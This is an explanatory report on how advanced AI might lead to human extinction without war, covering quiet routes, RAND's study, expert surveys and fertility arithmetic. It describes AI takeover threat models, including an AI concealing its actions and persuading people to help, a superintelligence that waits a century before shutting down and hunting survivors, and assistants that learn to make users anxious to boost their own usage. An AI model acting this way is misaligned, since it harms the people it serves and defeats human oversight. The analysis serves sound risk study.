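# How advanced AI could lead to human extinction without a war between people and machines

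## What does human extinction without a war mean?

Extinction without a war is the hypothesis that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to the death of every human without armed machines attacking anyone. People might stop having children or become unable to buy food, or the systems that keep them alive might break down after everyone has forgotten how to repair them. Writers have imagined machines displacing people in such ways since the 1860s, and since about 2000 philosophers and computer scientists have tried to sort the possibilities and judge which are worth worrying about. Most accounts describe in detail how people could lose control, skills or income, but only briefly how those losses would kill everyone.

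### Three endings

People debating AI use "extinction" to mean very different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three of them.

*Human extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. It could happen peacefully, if births stopped worldwide and the last person died of old age a century later. A plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not be extinction, because about eighty million people would still be alive. Universal infertility would not count either while anyone survived, since the survivors might find a technical remedy.

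*Irreversible collapse* means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to keep or rebuild a civilisation, though some people may live on. For example, power, transport and trade might fail for good, leaving a few million survivors to farm for subsistence on a planet whose easily mined coal, oil and ores are gone. Their descendants might never rebuild industry. But even five centuries without industry would not prove that recovery is impossible, so a claim that the collapse is permanent needs its own evidence.

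*Permanent disempowerment* means that people lose their influence over the course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without anyone dying or even being poor. For example, ten billion healthy people might vote in every election, but no result could change what an automated economy builds or whom it serves.

None of the three implies another. A prosperous species can lose its say for ever, and a species that has lost nine-tenths of its members can recover. Sienicki and Sienicki turn this into a piece of probability accounting. Let C stand for an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E for the event that humanity reaches any of the three endings, and Q for the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

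P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers endings that happen without such a catastrophe, including a slow loss of influence. A forecaster who estimates only the chance of a disaster and the chance of recovering from one implicitly sets that term to zero. But E combines the three endings, so even a large last term would not show that anyone dies.

The phrase "existential risk" has the same problem. A standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A probability of existential catastrophe from AI therefore includes outcomes other than extinction. Grey and Segerie, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), reserve "catastrophic" for a less final harm, one that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population and still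 allows recovery. They add that earlier work rates irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable.

Claims about extinction need the strongest arguments because people live almost everywhere, they rely on infrastructure to different degrees, and some would adapt to the loss of everything modern. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain how even the last survivors would die. A RAND study examined this problem for particular technologies.

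### What the phrase leaves out, and what remains

"Without a war" excludes the scenarios familiar from films. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists several of them: swarms of cheap armed drones, a robotic army that obeys a mistaken command, and nuclear planning software that chooses a pre-emptive strike. The remaining routes also involve no takeover, meaning AI systems suddenly seizing control through force or deception.

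Bostrom gives a reason not to dismiss extinction without a war. People judge a future plausible partly by how often they have met it in stories, and a battle against robot warriors makes a better film than an extinction that nobody fights. He suggests shifting some belief towards the boring hypotheses to correct for this bias, though the correction isn't evidence for any particular one of them.

Six routes remain:

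- Abundance could make people complacent. Machines would supply food, medicine, company and amusement, and people with little left to strive for might raise fewer and fewer children. The population would shrink through births that never happen.
- Dependence could become impossible to undo. In the strict sense, dependence is a state in which withdrawing AI would cause harm that people could not make good in time. Deskilling, the loss of a human skill because a machine now exercises it, is one way to get there.
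- People could lose confidence in their own judgement. Machine advice would prove right so often that they stopped checking it, and a grave error would then meet nobody ready to overrule it. Psychologists already know a milder form, automation bias: the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.
- The economy could stop providing for people. Wages would fall away if machines did all work more cheaply, and land, energy and water might go to whichever uses paid best. Feeding people might not be among them.
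- Automated control systems could fail. Software helps to run power grids, water supply and the movement of food, and one fault can disable several systems that engineers meant as backups for each other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.
- A small group could control the AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and workers. A group whose machines did all that work could neglect everyone else, or decide to be rid of them.

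Even without a war between people and machines, extinction could involve killing. In the small-group route, a few people could use their machines to kill everyone else. This would not count as a war between people and machines because humans would be directing the killing, but it would hardly be less violent.

### Early statements: Butler, Forster, Kaczynski

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote it under the pseudonym "Cellarius". He applied the new theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines and concluded, not altogether seriously, that people were building their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better for it, since owners generally treat their animals kindly. He also argued that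 machines would keep people alive because they need someone to build, feed and repair them. Butler saw that this reason would no longer hold once machines could reproduce by themselves, but he thought that prospect was remote.

All this is disempowerment without any deaths. Butler ends the letter by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if his readers find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. On this view, people are in charge only if they could still switch the machines off and manage without them. Butler later put the piece into his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as "The Book of the Machines", according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

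E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) ends in collapse. Humanity lives underground, each person in a cell where the Machine supplies food, music, a bath or a bed at the press of a button. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds. People begin to pray to the Machine, though nobody, including the specialists, understands all of it. Then the music jars, the bath water stinks and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. Each time, people complain and then get used to it. When beds fail all over the world, the committee responsible for repairs admits that the repair system itself needs repair. Finally, communication, light and air fail, and the inhabitants die in the tunnels.

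Forster's short story has no value as evidence, but its account of causes is unusually complete. People lose skills and get used to putting up with faults, and the backup fails along with the thing it was supposed to mend. Comfort alone never shrinks the population, because the Machine keeps deaths from exceeding births. The species also survives. A dying man tells his mother that he has met outcasts on the surface, who can do without the Machine because it does not feed them.

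Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber, described both drift and elite control in one passage of his manifesto, which American newspapers printed in 1995. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning who had written it. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes it at length. Joy calls Kaczynski's bombings, which killed three people, criminally insane, but says he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

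Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so that no human work is necessary. The machines then either make their own decisions or remain under human control.

If the machines make the decisions, Kaczynski expects humanity to drift into dependence on them, rather than hand over power on purpose or have it seized. As society grows more complex and machine decisions bring better results than human ones, people delegate more decisions to machines. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complicated for any human to make intelligently. People can no longer switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". This is Butler's test again, but Kaczynski gives a reason for each step. He declines to guess what happens afterwards, saying only that humanity would be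 at the machines' mercy. The passage therefore describes disempowerment, but no mechanism by which it would lead to extinction.

If people keep control, he expects a tiny elite to control the large systems. He thinks this is already true, but better techniques would give the elite greater control over the masses, and the end of human labour would make the masses "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. A soft-hearted one might keep everybody fed, healthy and occupied with hobbies, and engineer away the wish for anything more. That would leave people in the condition of domestic animals, a prospect Butler had thought rather agreeable.

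Even the two deadly versions fall short of human extinction as defined above, because the elite survives, and Kaczynski gives no reason why it would die out too. The larger weakness is the premise that machines do *all* things better. Much of the argument is less convincing if people remain useful at something the system needs.

In a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, Joy found a route that does lead to extinction. Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space and drive prices so high that people could no longer afford to stay alive. He compares this to what happened to the South American marsupials, most of which disappeared after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. But he adds that markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax robot labour and support people in style, "perhaps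 for a long while".

When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was talking about humans merging with robots, and he meant it as reassurance. But getting used to gradual change is also how things go wrong in Forster's story, where people come to accept foul bath water.

### Agents, alignment and stand-in measures

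Butler, Forster and Kaczynski write about "the machines" almost as a single thing. Later writers use more precise terms, and the rest of this report depends on three of them.

An AI *agent* is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. A system that chooses its own intermediate steps, carries them out, looks at the result and continues without asking for approval each time is much more of an agent than a chatbot that replies to a question and stops. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much freedom people grant an agent from how reliably the agent uses it. For example, a company can give wide permissions to an agent that performs poorly on long tasks.

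The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell use *alignment* in a narrow sense, to mean the problem of making sure that one AI system serves the interests of one user. In *TASRA* (2023), they stress that solving this problem would resolve little for society as a whole, because harm can also come from the interaction of many systems, or from people who misuse a system that does exactly what they ask. Grey and Segerie use *misalignment* to mean that a system pursues goals different from those that people intended. Misalignment requires neither consciousness nor ill will.

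*Optimising for a stand-in measure* is a common way for misalignment to arise. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they train a system on something they can count, and the system gets better at that instead. Critch and Russell describe a fictional company whose email assistant learns from whether users send the replies it drafts. The company assumes that more use means more benefit. But users send more of the drafts when the assistant's private notes make them nervous about the other person, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. After some years, a large part of the population is anxious, secretive and easily offended, which the company never intended.

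In a companion story, governments adopt mediation software that learns to maximise engagement. It settles a series of small disputes, but the treaties become so complicated that no foreign ministry can manage them without help. Critch and Russell call this pattern racketeering, in which a system that learns from how much people use it may learn to create the problems that make them need it. Both stories are fiction, but they show how an ordinary engineering shortcut could lead to dependence without any machine being hostile.

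### How later authors sort the routes

Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential risks into four classes. In *bangs*, a relatively sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. In *crunches*, human life continues but can never develop into what he calls posthumanity, roughly a civilisation with capacities far beyond those of present humans. In *shrieks*, posthumanity arrives in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In *whimpers*, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

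Bostrom's two main examples of a "whimper" are evolutionary pressures that erode the core values of an advanced civilisation, and a slow conquest by extraterrestrials. He doesn't use the term for a quiet human extinction, although it sounds suited to one. The routes that concern ordinary humans fall into his other classes. A small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals counts as a shriek, and a collapse without recovery is a crunch. A slow dying-out of present-day people hardly fits any class, because bangs have to be sudden and whimpers require posthumans to exist already. Bostrom lists a gradual loss of human fertility among the hazards he sets aside as too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster.

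Turchin and Denkenberger include slow decline in their grid of AI catastrophes. One axis is the AI's level of power, from narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, up to a system that rules the planet. The other is the source of the agency, which can be human error, human malice, the AI itself, the interaction of many agents, or no agent at all. They use "catastrophe" for both extinction and the end of civilisation, so the grid does not separate the two.

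Most of the quiet routes in that grid are near the bottom of the power scale. Narrow AI is enough to cause an accident in critical infrastructure, mass unemployment, super-addictive entertainment and drugs, worldwide computer surveillance, or an automated economy that carries on without human purposes. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a slow decline only if superintelligence never appears, or appears without upheaval. They compare this decline to an animal losing its ecological niche, and suggest that humans could be in the position of an endangered species in about a hundred years. They do not derive that figure, and it refers to humans becoming endangered rather than extinct.

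Critch and Russell classify the risks by accountability instead. They borrow the fault tree, a diagram safety engineers use to map every way a system can fail, and ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. One type covers diffuse responsibility, where no single institution is chiefly to blame. In others, an identifiable creator releases AI whose effects are bigger than expected or worse than expected, or proceeds with indifference to the harm. The list ends with the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

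Diffuse responsibility is the type that matters most here. Critch and Russell give a real example, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. In their fictional example, the Production Web, people don't step in in time. Companies adopt software that automates management, and competitors that keep human staff cannot match their prices. The automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade mostly with each other, until as a group they need nothing from outside. Living standards rise for years. By the time people agree that the web no longer serves them, they rely on it for basic needs and cannot stop it, and it is using up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

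This scenario is unusual in stating a cause of death. It rests on two strong assumptions, that the firms could run a closed loop of production and that governments would fail to act during the prosperous years. Critch and Russell also leave several endings open. At best, people manage a shutdown and endure decades of deprivation, possibly famine. At worst, humanity perishes before it can organise a defence, or an armed conflict breaks out with the automated companies, which would no longer fit the idea of extinction without a war. In the similar hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

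The table matches each of the six routes with the nearest entry in each scheme. The matches are rough because neither scheme was based on this list.

| Route | Turchin and Denkenberger: power and agency | Critch and Russell: accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and complacency | Narrow AI; no agent (super-addictive drug) | Worse than expected |
| Dependence | Narrow AI; computerised industry | Diffuse responsibility |
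| Loss of confidence in judgement | No entry of its own | Bigger or worse than expected |
| Economy stops providing | Narrow to human-level AI; many agents interacting | Diffuse responsibility |
| Failure of control systems | Narrow AI; human error or sabotage | Depends on whether the failure was an accident |
| Control by a small group | Narrow AI; surveillance state or decisive advantage | Indifference or deliberate use |

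People can use a scheme based on power to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare, and one based on accountability to see whom to regulate, or that there is nobody in particular to regulate. Loss of confidence in human judgement fits neither very well. Grey and Segerie make more room for it with a third class of risk alongside misuse and misalignment. These systemic risks arise as AI spreads through institutions, and they do not require any single system to behave badly. They include power concentration and mass unemployment, as well as two risks closer to loss of confidence in human judgement: epistemic erosion, in which people find it ever harder to tell truth from fiction, and enfeeblement, in which they come to rely on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

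## How hard would it be for AI to end the human species?

For any of the six routes to end in extinction, everyone must die, including people who live far from any city and have never owned a computer. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. They looked at deliberate attempts rather than the quiet routes, but much of their reasoning about survivors applies to both.

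### The RAND study

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), an article in Scientific American, explains *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered to be wiped out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

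They examined three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

RAND's researchers think nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* lists nuclear war and the famine that would follow, along with the malicious use of AI, among the threats that could lead to extinction within 75 years. But the commission considers extinction from either cause improbable, so it disagrees with RAND less than its list suggests.

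The team judged an engineered pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to kill them another way.

Ordinary climate change would not cause human extinction, because people would move to places that stayed habitable, even if those were only near the poles. Deliberately heating the planet much further could leave nowhere habitable.

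So the hypothesis did not survive intact. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of everyone, though not completely out of the question. An AI would need four things:

- a goal that involves human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
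- the ability to carry on without people, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society had begun to collapse

The team thinks an AI would need all four of these to succeed, and that someone could plausibly build an AI that has them, perhaps without meaning to.

### How many survivors are enough?

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of its victims sounds as final as a disease can be. But if it infected everybody, it would still spare one person in ten thousand. With about eight billion people alive,

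8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000.

That is roughly the population of San Francisco. A disease that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,000.

Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar threshold in 2022, when it asked people to estimate extinction risks and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Vermeer's figure is a round number and the institute's is a working definition, so neither is a measured limit. To leave fewer than 5,000 people, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

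The distribution of survivors matters as well as their number. If 800,000 survivors were spread evenly over the places where people live now, a city of a million would have a hundred of them and most villages would have none. Many survivors would never meet a partner. But disasters don't kill evenly. An island that a disease never reached would keep its whole population, and 5,000 people who already live together and know how to fish are in a much better position than 5,000 strangers spread over six continents.

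### Does this apply to slow, unintended processes?

Vermeer stresses that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This conclusion covers only the three threats the team studied, so it does not rule out AI ending the species unintentionally in some other way. The team did not study falling births, an economy that stops feeding people, or a society that can no longer repair its own machines.

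Three of the four capabilities matter much less in a slow process. Nobody has to aim at extinction if people stop having children. AI systems don't have to hide anything if people buy them and like them. And an AI doesn't have to seize a factory if the owners have already put the AI in charge. David Krueger, who heads the non-profit Evitable, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing more and more power to AI as it automates the economy.

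Machines' ability to run without people strongly affects the risk, but in opposite directions on different routes to extinction. Butler's reason for machines to keep people alive disappears once the machines can run by themselves, and they could then go on taking land and water from people for centuries. If the machines break down, everyone who relied on them is in danger, but people who never relied on them are no worse off. Forster's outcasts on the surface survive for this reason. Anyone arguing that a slow route would end in extinction therefore has to explain either why a working system would keep encroaching on the last independent communities or why a broken one would harm them.

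The slowness of a decline could make extinction either less or more likely. A decline that takes a century gives people time to notice it and change course. But it might never give any community a reason to isolate itself, whereas a pandemic frightens people into doing so.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, raised two main objections in its reply to the RAND study. First, a very capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three threats that RAND chose, and nobody can predict what something much cleverer than people would do. Second, and more importantly, those who take power rarely do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of nine million. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means it liked. It would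 not need to hurry, since its control would probably last and it might have billions of years.

This is a good objection to using RAND's test to measure the risk from takeover, because an AI would not have to kill eight billion people who were free to hide and fight back. But the Rotterdam example is about how people lose control. The objection still needs a reason why whoever has control would want everyone dead or let everyone die.

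Even without a takeover, a small yearly risk of extinction adds up over time. Suppose people gradually and permanently lost all influence, and from then on faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. The risk would be about 1 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over ten thousand years. This calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls. People who kept full control of their future would also face some chance of extinction every year, so anyone who blames extinction on disempowerment has to show that it raises that chance. Disempowerment might raise the chance if people could no longer respond to a disaster, or lower it if the machines were good at preventing disasters and had some reason to protect people.

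### Each link needs its own argument

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain of steps that could lead to a permanent ending. An AI system starts a harmful process, the process has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe from which people do not recover. Some of these steps may happen together, but each requires its own evidence. For example, showing that software can black out a region does not show that the blackout would spread to every continent, or that people would still be without food ten years later.

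Splitting the argument into steps also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If there are five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 3 per cent. That figure covers only one route to extinction, however, and others may remain open even if that one is blocked.

The part of the risk that passes through a catastrophe is the first term of Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, p × (1 − Q), with p short for P(C). They give no numbers, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of the catastrophe and a 98 per cent chance of then avoiding all three endings, so that p is 0.05 and Q is 0.98. The risk is then

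0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Raising p from 5 to 10 per cent would double this. So would lowering Q from 98 to 96 per cent, a change that most people would hardly notice. Public argument is mostly about p, yet when recovery is likely, a small mistake about Q can matter just as much.

Sienicki and Sienicki define a separate Q for each ending, because the one-in-a-thousand figure would cover other endings as well as extinction. If the chance of avoiding extinction after the catastrophe were 99.9 per cent, the risk of extinction would be 0.05 × 0.001, or one in twenty thousand. They warn against multiplying the separate Qs to get the overall Q. The endings aren't independent, since a society that has lost its industry may also be easier to dominate.

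None of this helps with a population that shrinks for two hundred years because people have few children. That risk is part of the formula's second term, and someone has to estimate it directly.

### Four ways it could finish

Advanced AI could lead to human extinction without a war in four main ways, though three of them would probably leave survivors unless something else also went wrong.

| Final cause | Who might be left | What else would have to happen |
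|---|---|---|
| Births fail, and too few children replace the dead | Communities that go on having children | They stop too, or their children leave and adopt the habits of everyone else |
| Life support fails, and food, water or medicine stops arriving | People who feed themselves without the system | Hunger, violence or disease spreads to them as well |
| The habitat becomes unfit to live in | Perhaps nobody | Nothing, if the damage is worldwide and lasts |
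| A few people let the rest die | Those few, and anyone beyond their reach | The few also die out |

Habitat loss is the only one of the four that could by itself reach every fishing village and mountain valley. It is also the one that RAND judged would need a deliberate effort. In Critch and Russell's story, automated companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Nobody in the story wants people dead, but the companies deliberately keep producing, so the harm is neither clearly accidental nor clearly intended. RAND's finding about accidents doesn't settle whether an economy could destroy the habitat this way, but it suggests that the damage would have to be much worse than ordinary global warming.

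The causes could also follow one another. Falling births might reduce humanity to a few thousand people in one region, where a single epidemic or failed harvest could kill everyone, which no epidemic could do to a population of eight billion. This seems more believable than extinction from any one cause alone. But it also requires more events to happen, and the people in that region would have had generations to respond to the decline.

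### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, it carried out the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results, from December 2024, in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures. On the general question about the worst outcomes, respondents gave a mean chance of 18.3 per cent and a median of 10 per cent, up from a median of 5 per cent a year earlier. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

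The wording of the survey question matters more than the exact percentage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question from the 2023 round, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio describes the new question in the same terms. A researcher who thinks that people will probably survive but may well lose all influence could honestly answer 10 per cent while putting extinction close to zero. The question also sets no deadline.

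The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about a tenth replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The results can depend heavily on who responds. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent.

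The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about extinction separately. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause it by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurately predicting short-term events, gave 0.38 per cent. These figures are now old, because the tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

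The tournament also asked about a lesser disaster, which the institute's Ezra Karger defines in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. AI experts put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 12 per cent, and superforecasters at 2.13 per cent.

The two sets of answers give a rough idea of how likely forecasters think survival is. If every extinction began with the lesser disaster, the AI experts' answers would imply about a 75 per cent chance that the species survives it, and the superforecasters' about 82 per cent. These estimates are crude because they come from dividing one median by another, and a slow extinction would not begin with the lesser disaster. Still, both are far below the 98 per cent in the invented example, which also allowed for collapse and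 disempowerment. With p at 5 per cent, lowering Q from 98 to 75 per cent would make the risk more than twelve times as high. Anyone RAND has convinced that some people nearly always survive should find the forecasters too pessimistic about this step.

The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent round, which asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the results. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1 and 0.88 per cent. When the institute told both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their estimates roughly doubled. These are not estimates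 of extinction, since more than seven billion people could still be alive after such a catastrophe.

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) comes closer to separating the routes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, revising their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* gives separate figures for power concentration, competition between developers and several other risks. However, the study's threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction. More than a million deaths, or about one person in eight thousand, would be enough, as would losses of over 100 billion dollars or severe damage to democracy.

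| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | Big Think |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | Big Think |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% | Insider.gr |
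| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.4% | Insider.gr |
| MIT's panel, 2025 | Power concentration causes a catastrophe in the study's broad sense | 2030 | 18% | Qazinform |

The estimates of extinction risk that made headlines in September 2026 were personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, quotes higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. The makers of the series admit that their sample isn't representative.

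Some critics think that none of these numbers should guide policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that people trust probabilities because most of them come from a tested method, and that no such method exists for extinction by AI. The objection applies only to this kind of forecast, and one of the newsletter's two writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that the usual way to check a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which is of little use for extinction because no one would survive to confirm a correct forecast. He describes a new project in which AI systems also forecast smaller losses that people could observe, such as a thousand deaths. The same systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion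 people by 2050 at below 5 per cent.

None of the surveys gives separate probabilities for extinction through the quiet routes and extinction after a takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel members, explaining how AI might kill a tenth of humanity, mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an uncontrolled AI turning on people, according to Insider.gr. Most of these are sudden and violent. The tournament's five-year window for this lesser disaster would also exclude most gradual declines.

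The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* comes closest to estimating the chance of slow harm. The institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. They stayed about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute then asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: major falls in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The median sceptic gave 30 per cent and the median worried participant 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement disappeared once the question allowed for slow change, but it also allowed for outcomes in which billions of people survive but are miserable.

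## Could abundance lead people to die out?

Abundance could contribute to extinction in two ways, and each needs its own evidence. People who have everything they need might stop guarding against epidemics, asteroids or failing machines, and one of those dangers might then kill them. Or people might find life without children so pleasant that each generation is smaller than the last, and humanity could then die out without anyone dying early.

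Abundance could also leave people without a sense of purpose, which Grey and Segerie call an "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a life's purpose. People would be safe and comfortable, but adrift because machines do every meaningful thing better. They could still raise children, so this is a different problem from dying out. Prosperity can also hide a loss of economic influence, but the population can still grow when that happens.

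### Comfort and vigilance

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines people who become too comfortable to protect themselves. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, wants to be rid of humanity and waits a hundred years while people build AI into transport, trade, factories, homes and friendships, and poverty disappears. Then it switches itself off everywhere at once. Stock supposes that 95 per cent of people would die within months, and that most of the rest would struggle because they would have no seeds, tools or knowledge of farming. Finally, the machines restart and hunt down whoever remains.

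Stock does not believe in such doomsday scenarios himself. In this one, most of the deaths come from dependence on machines, and comfort explains only why nobody had kept seeds, tools and skills in reserve. His figure of 95 per cent is a guess, and it would leave about 400 million people alive, so the scenario includes a hostile AI to kill the rest by force.

Rich people might not neglect protection against disasters, since wealth makes it easier to afford, but a smaller population has fewer people to share the cost. In *With a Whimper* (2023), the economic demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears give an example in which an asteroid will kill everyone unless people pay a fixed sum to deflect it. The sum is the same whether ten billion people are at risk or ten million. If both populations were equally rich per head, a 0.1 per cent tax on the larger one would raise more than a 50 per cent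 tax on the smaller.

A society that can afford to prepare for disasters may still not do so. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States did not fully replace the masks it had taken from its national stockpile, and it ran short when COVID-19 arrived. People seem to stop preparing for dangers they haven't faced recently, although tight budgets explain the failure to replace the masks at least as well as comfort does. An AI that made everyone rich might also watch for asteroids and new diseases, and human vigilance would then matter much less for as long as the AI worked.

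### How long a decline in births would take

The second claim, that comfort could reduce births until the species ends, is easier to quantify. The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Geruso and Spears explain that a population needs a rate slightly above two to replace itself. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more because some children die before adulthood. This replacement level is usually rounded to 2.1.

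If F is the fertility rate and it stays constant, each generation is F ÷ 2.1 times the size of the last. A population that starts with N people therefore has

N × (F ÷ 2.1)ⁿ

people after n generations. With F at 1.0, each generation is a little under half the size of the one before. Going from 8.2 billion people to 1,000 means shrinking by a factor of 8.2 million, which takes

ln(8,200,000) ÷ ln(2.1) ≈ 21 generations,

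or some 640 years if a generation lasts 30 years. With F at 1.5 it takes about 47 generations, or some 1,400 years. The examples in the table are places that had roughly these rates when Geruso and Spears wrote.

| Children per woman | Example | Each generation compared with the last | People left after 300 years | Time until 1,000 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | South Korea | 48% | 4.9 million | 640 years |
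| 1.5 | Europe | 71% | 280 million | 1,400 years |
| 1.66 | United States | 79% | 780 million | 2,000 years |
| 1.8 | South America | 86% | 1.8 billion | 3,100 years |

The formula treats a population as one generation at a time, but generations overlap, so numbers keep growing for decades after fertility has dropped below replacement. Geruso and Spears account for this with a model that follows the people born in each year as they grow up, have children and die. They use the United Nations' projection up to 2100, then assume that fertility in every country converges on a chosen rate. At 1.66 children per woman, births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to 20 million by the mid-2340s, and below 10 million a century later. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

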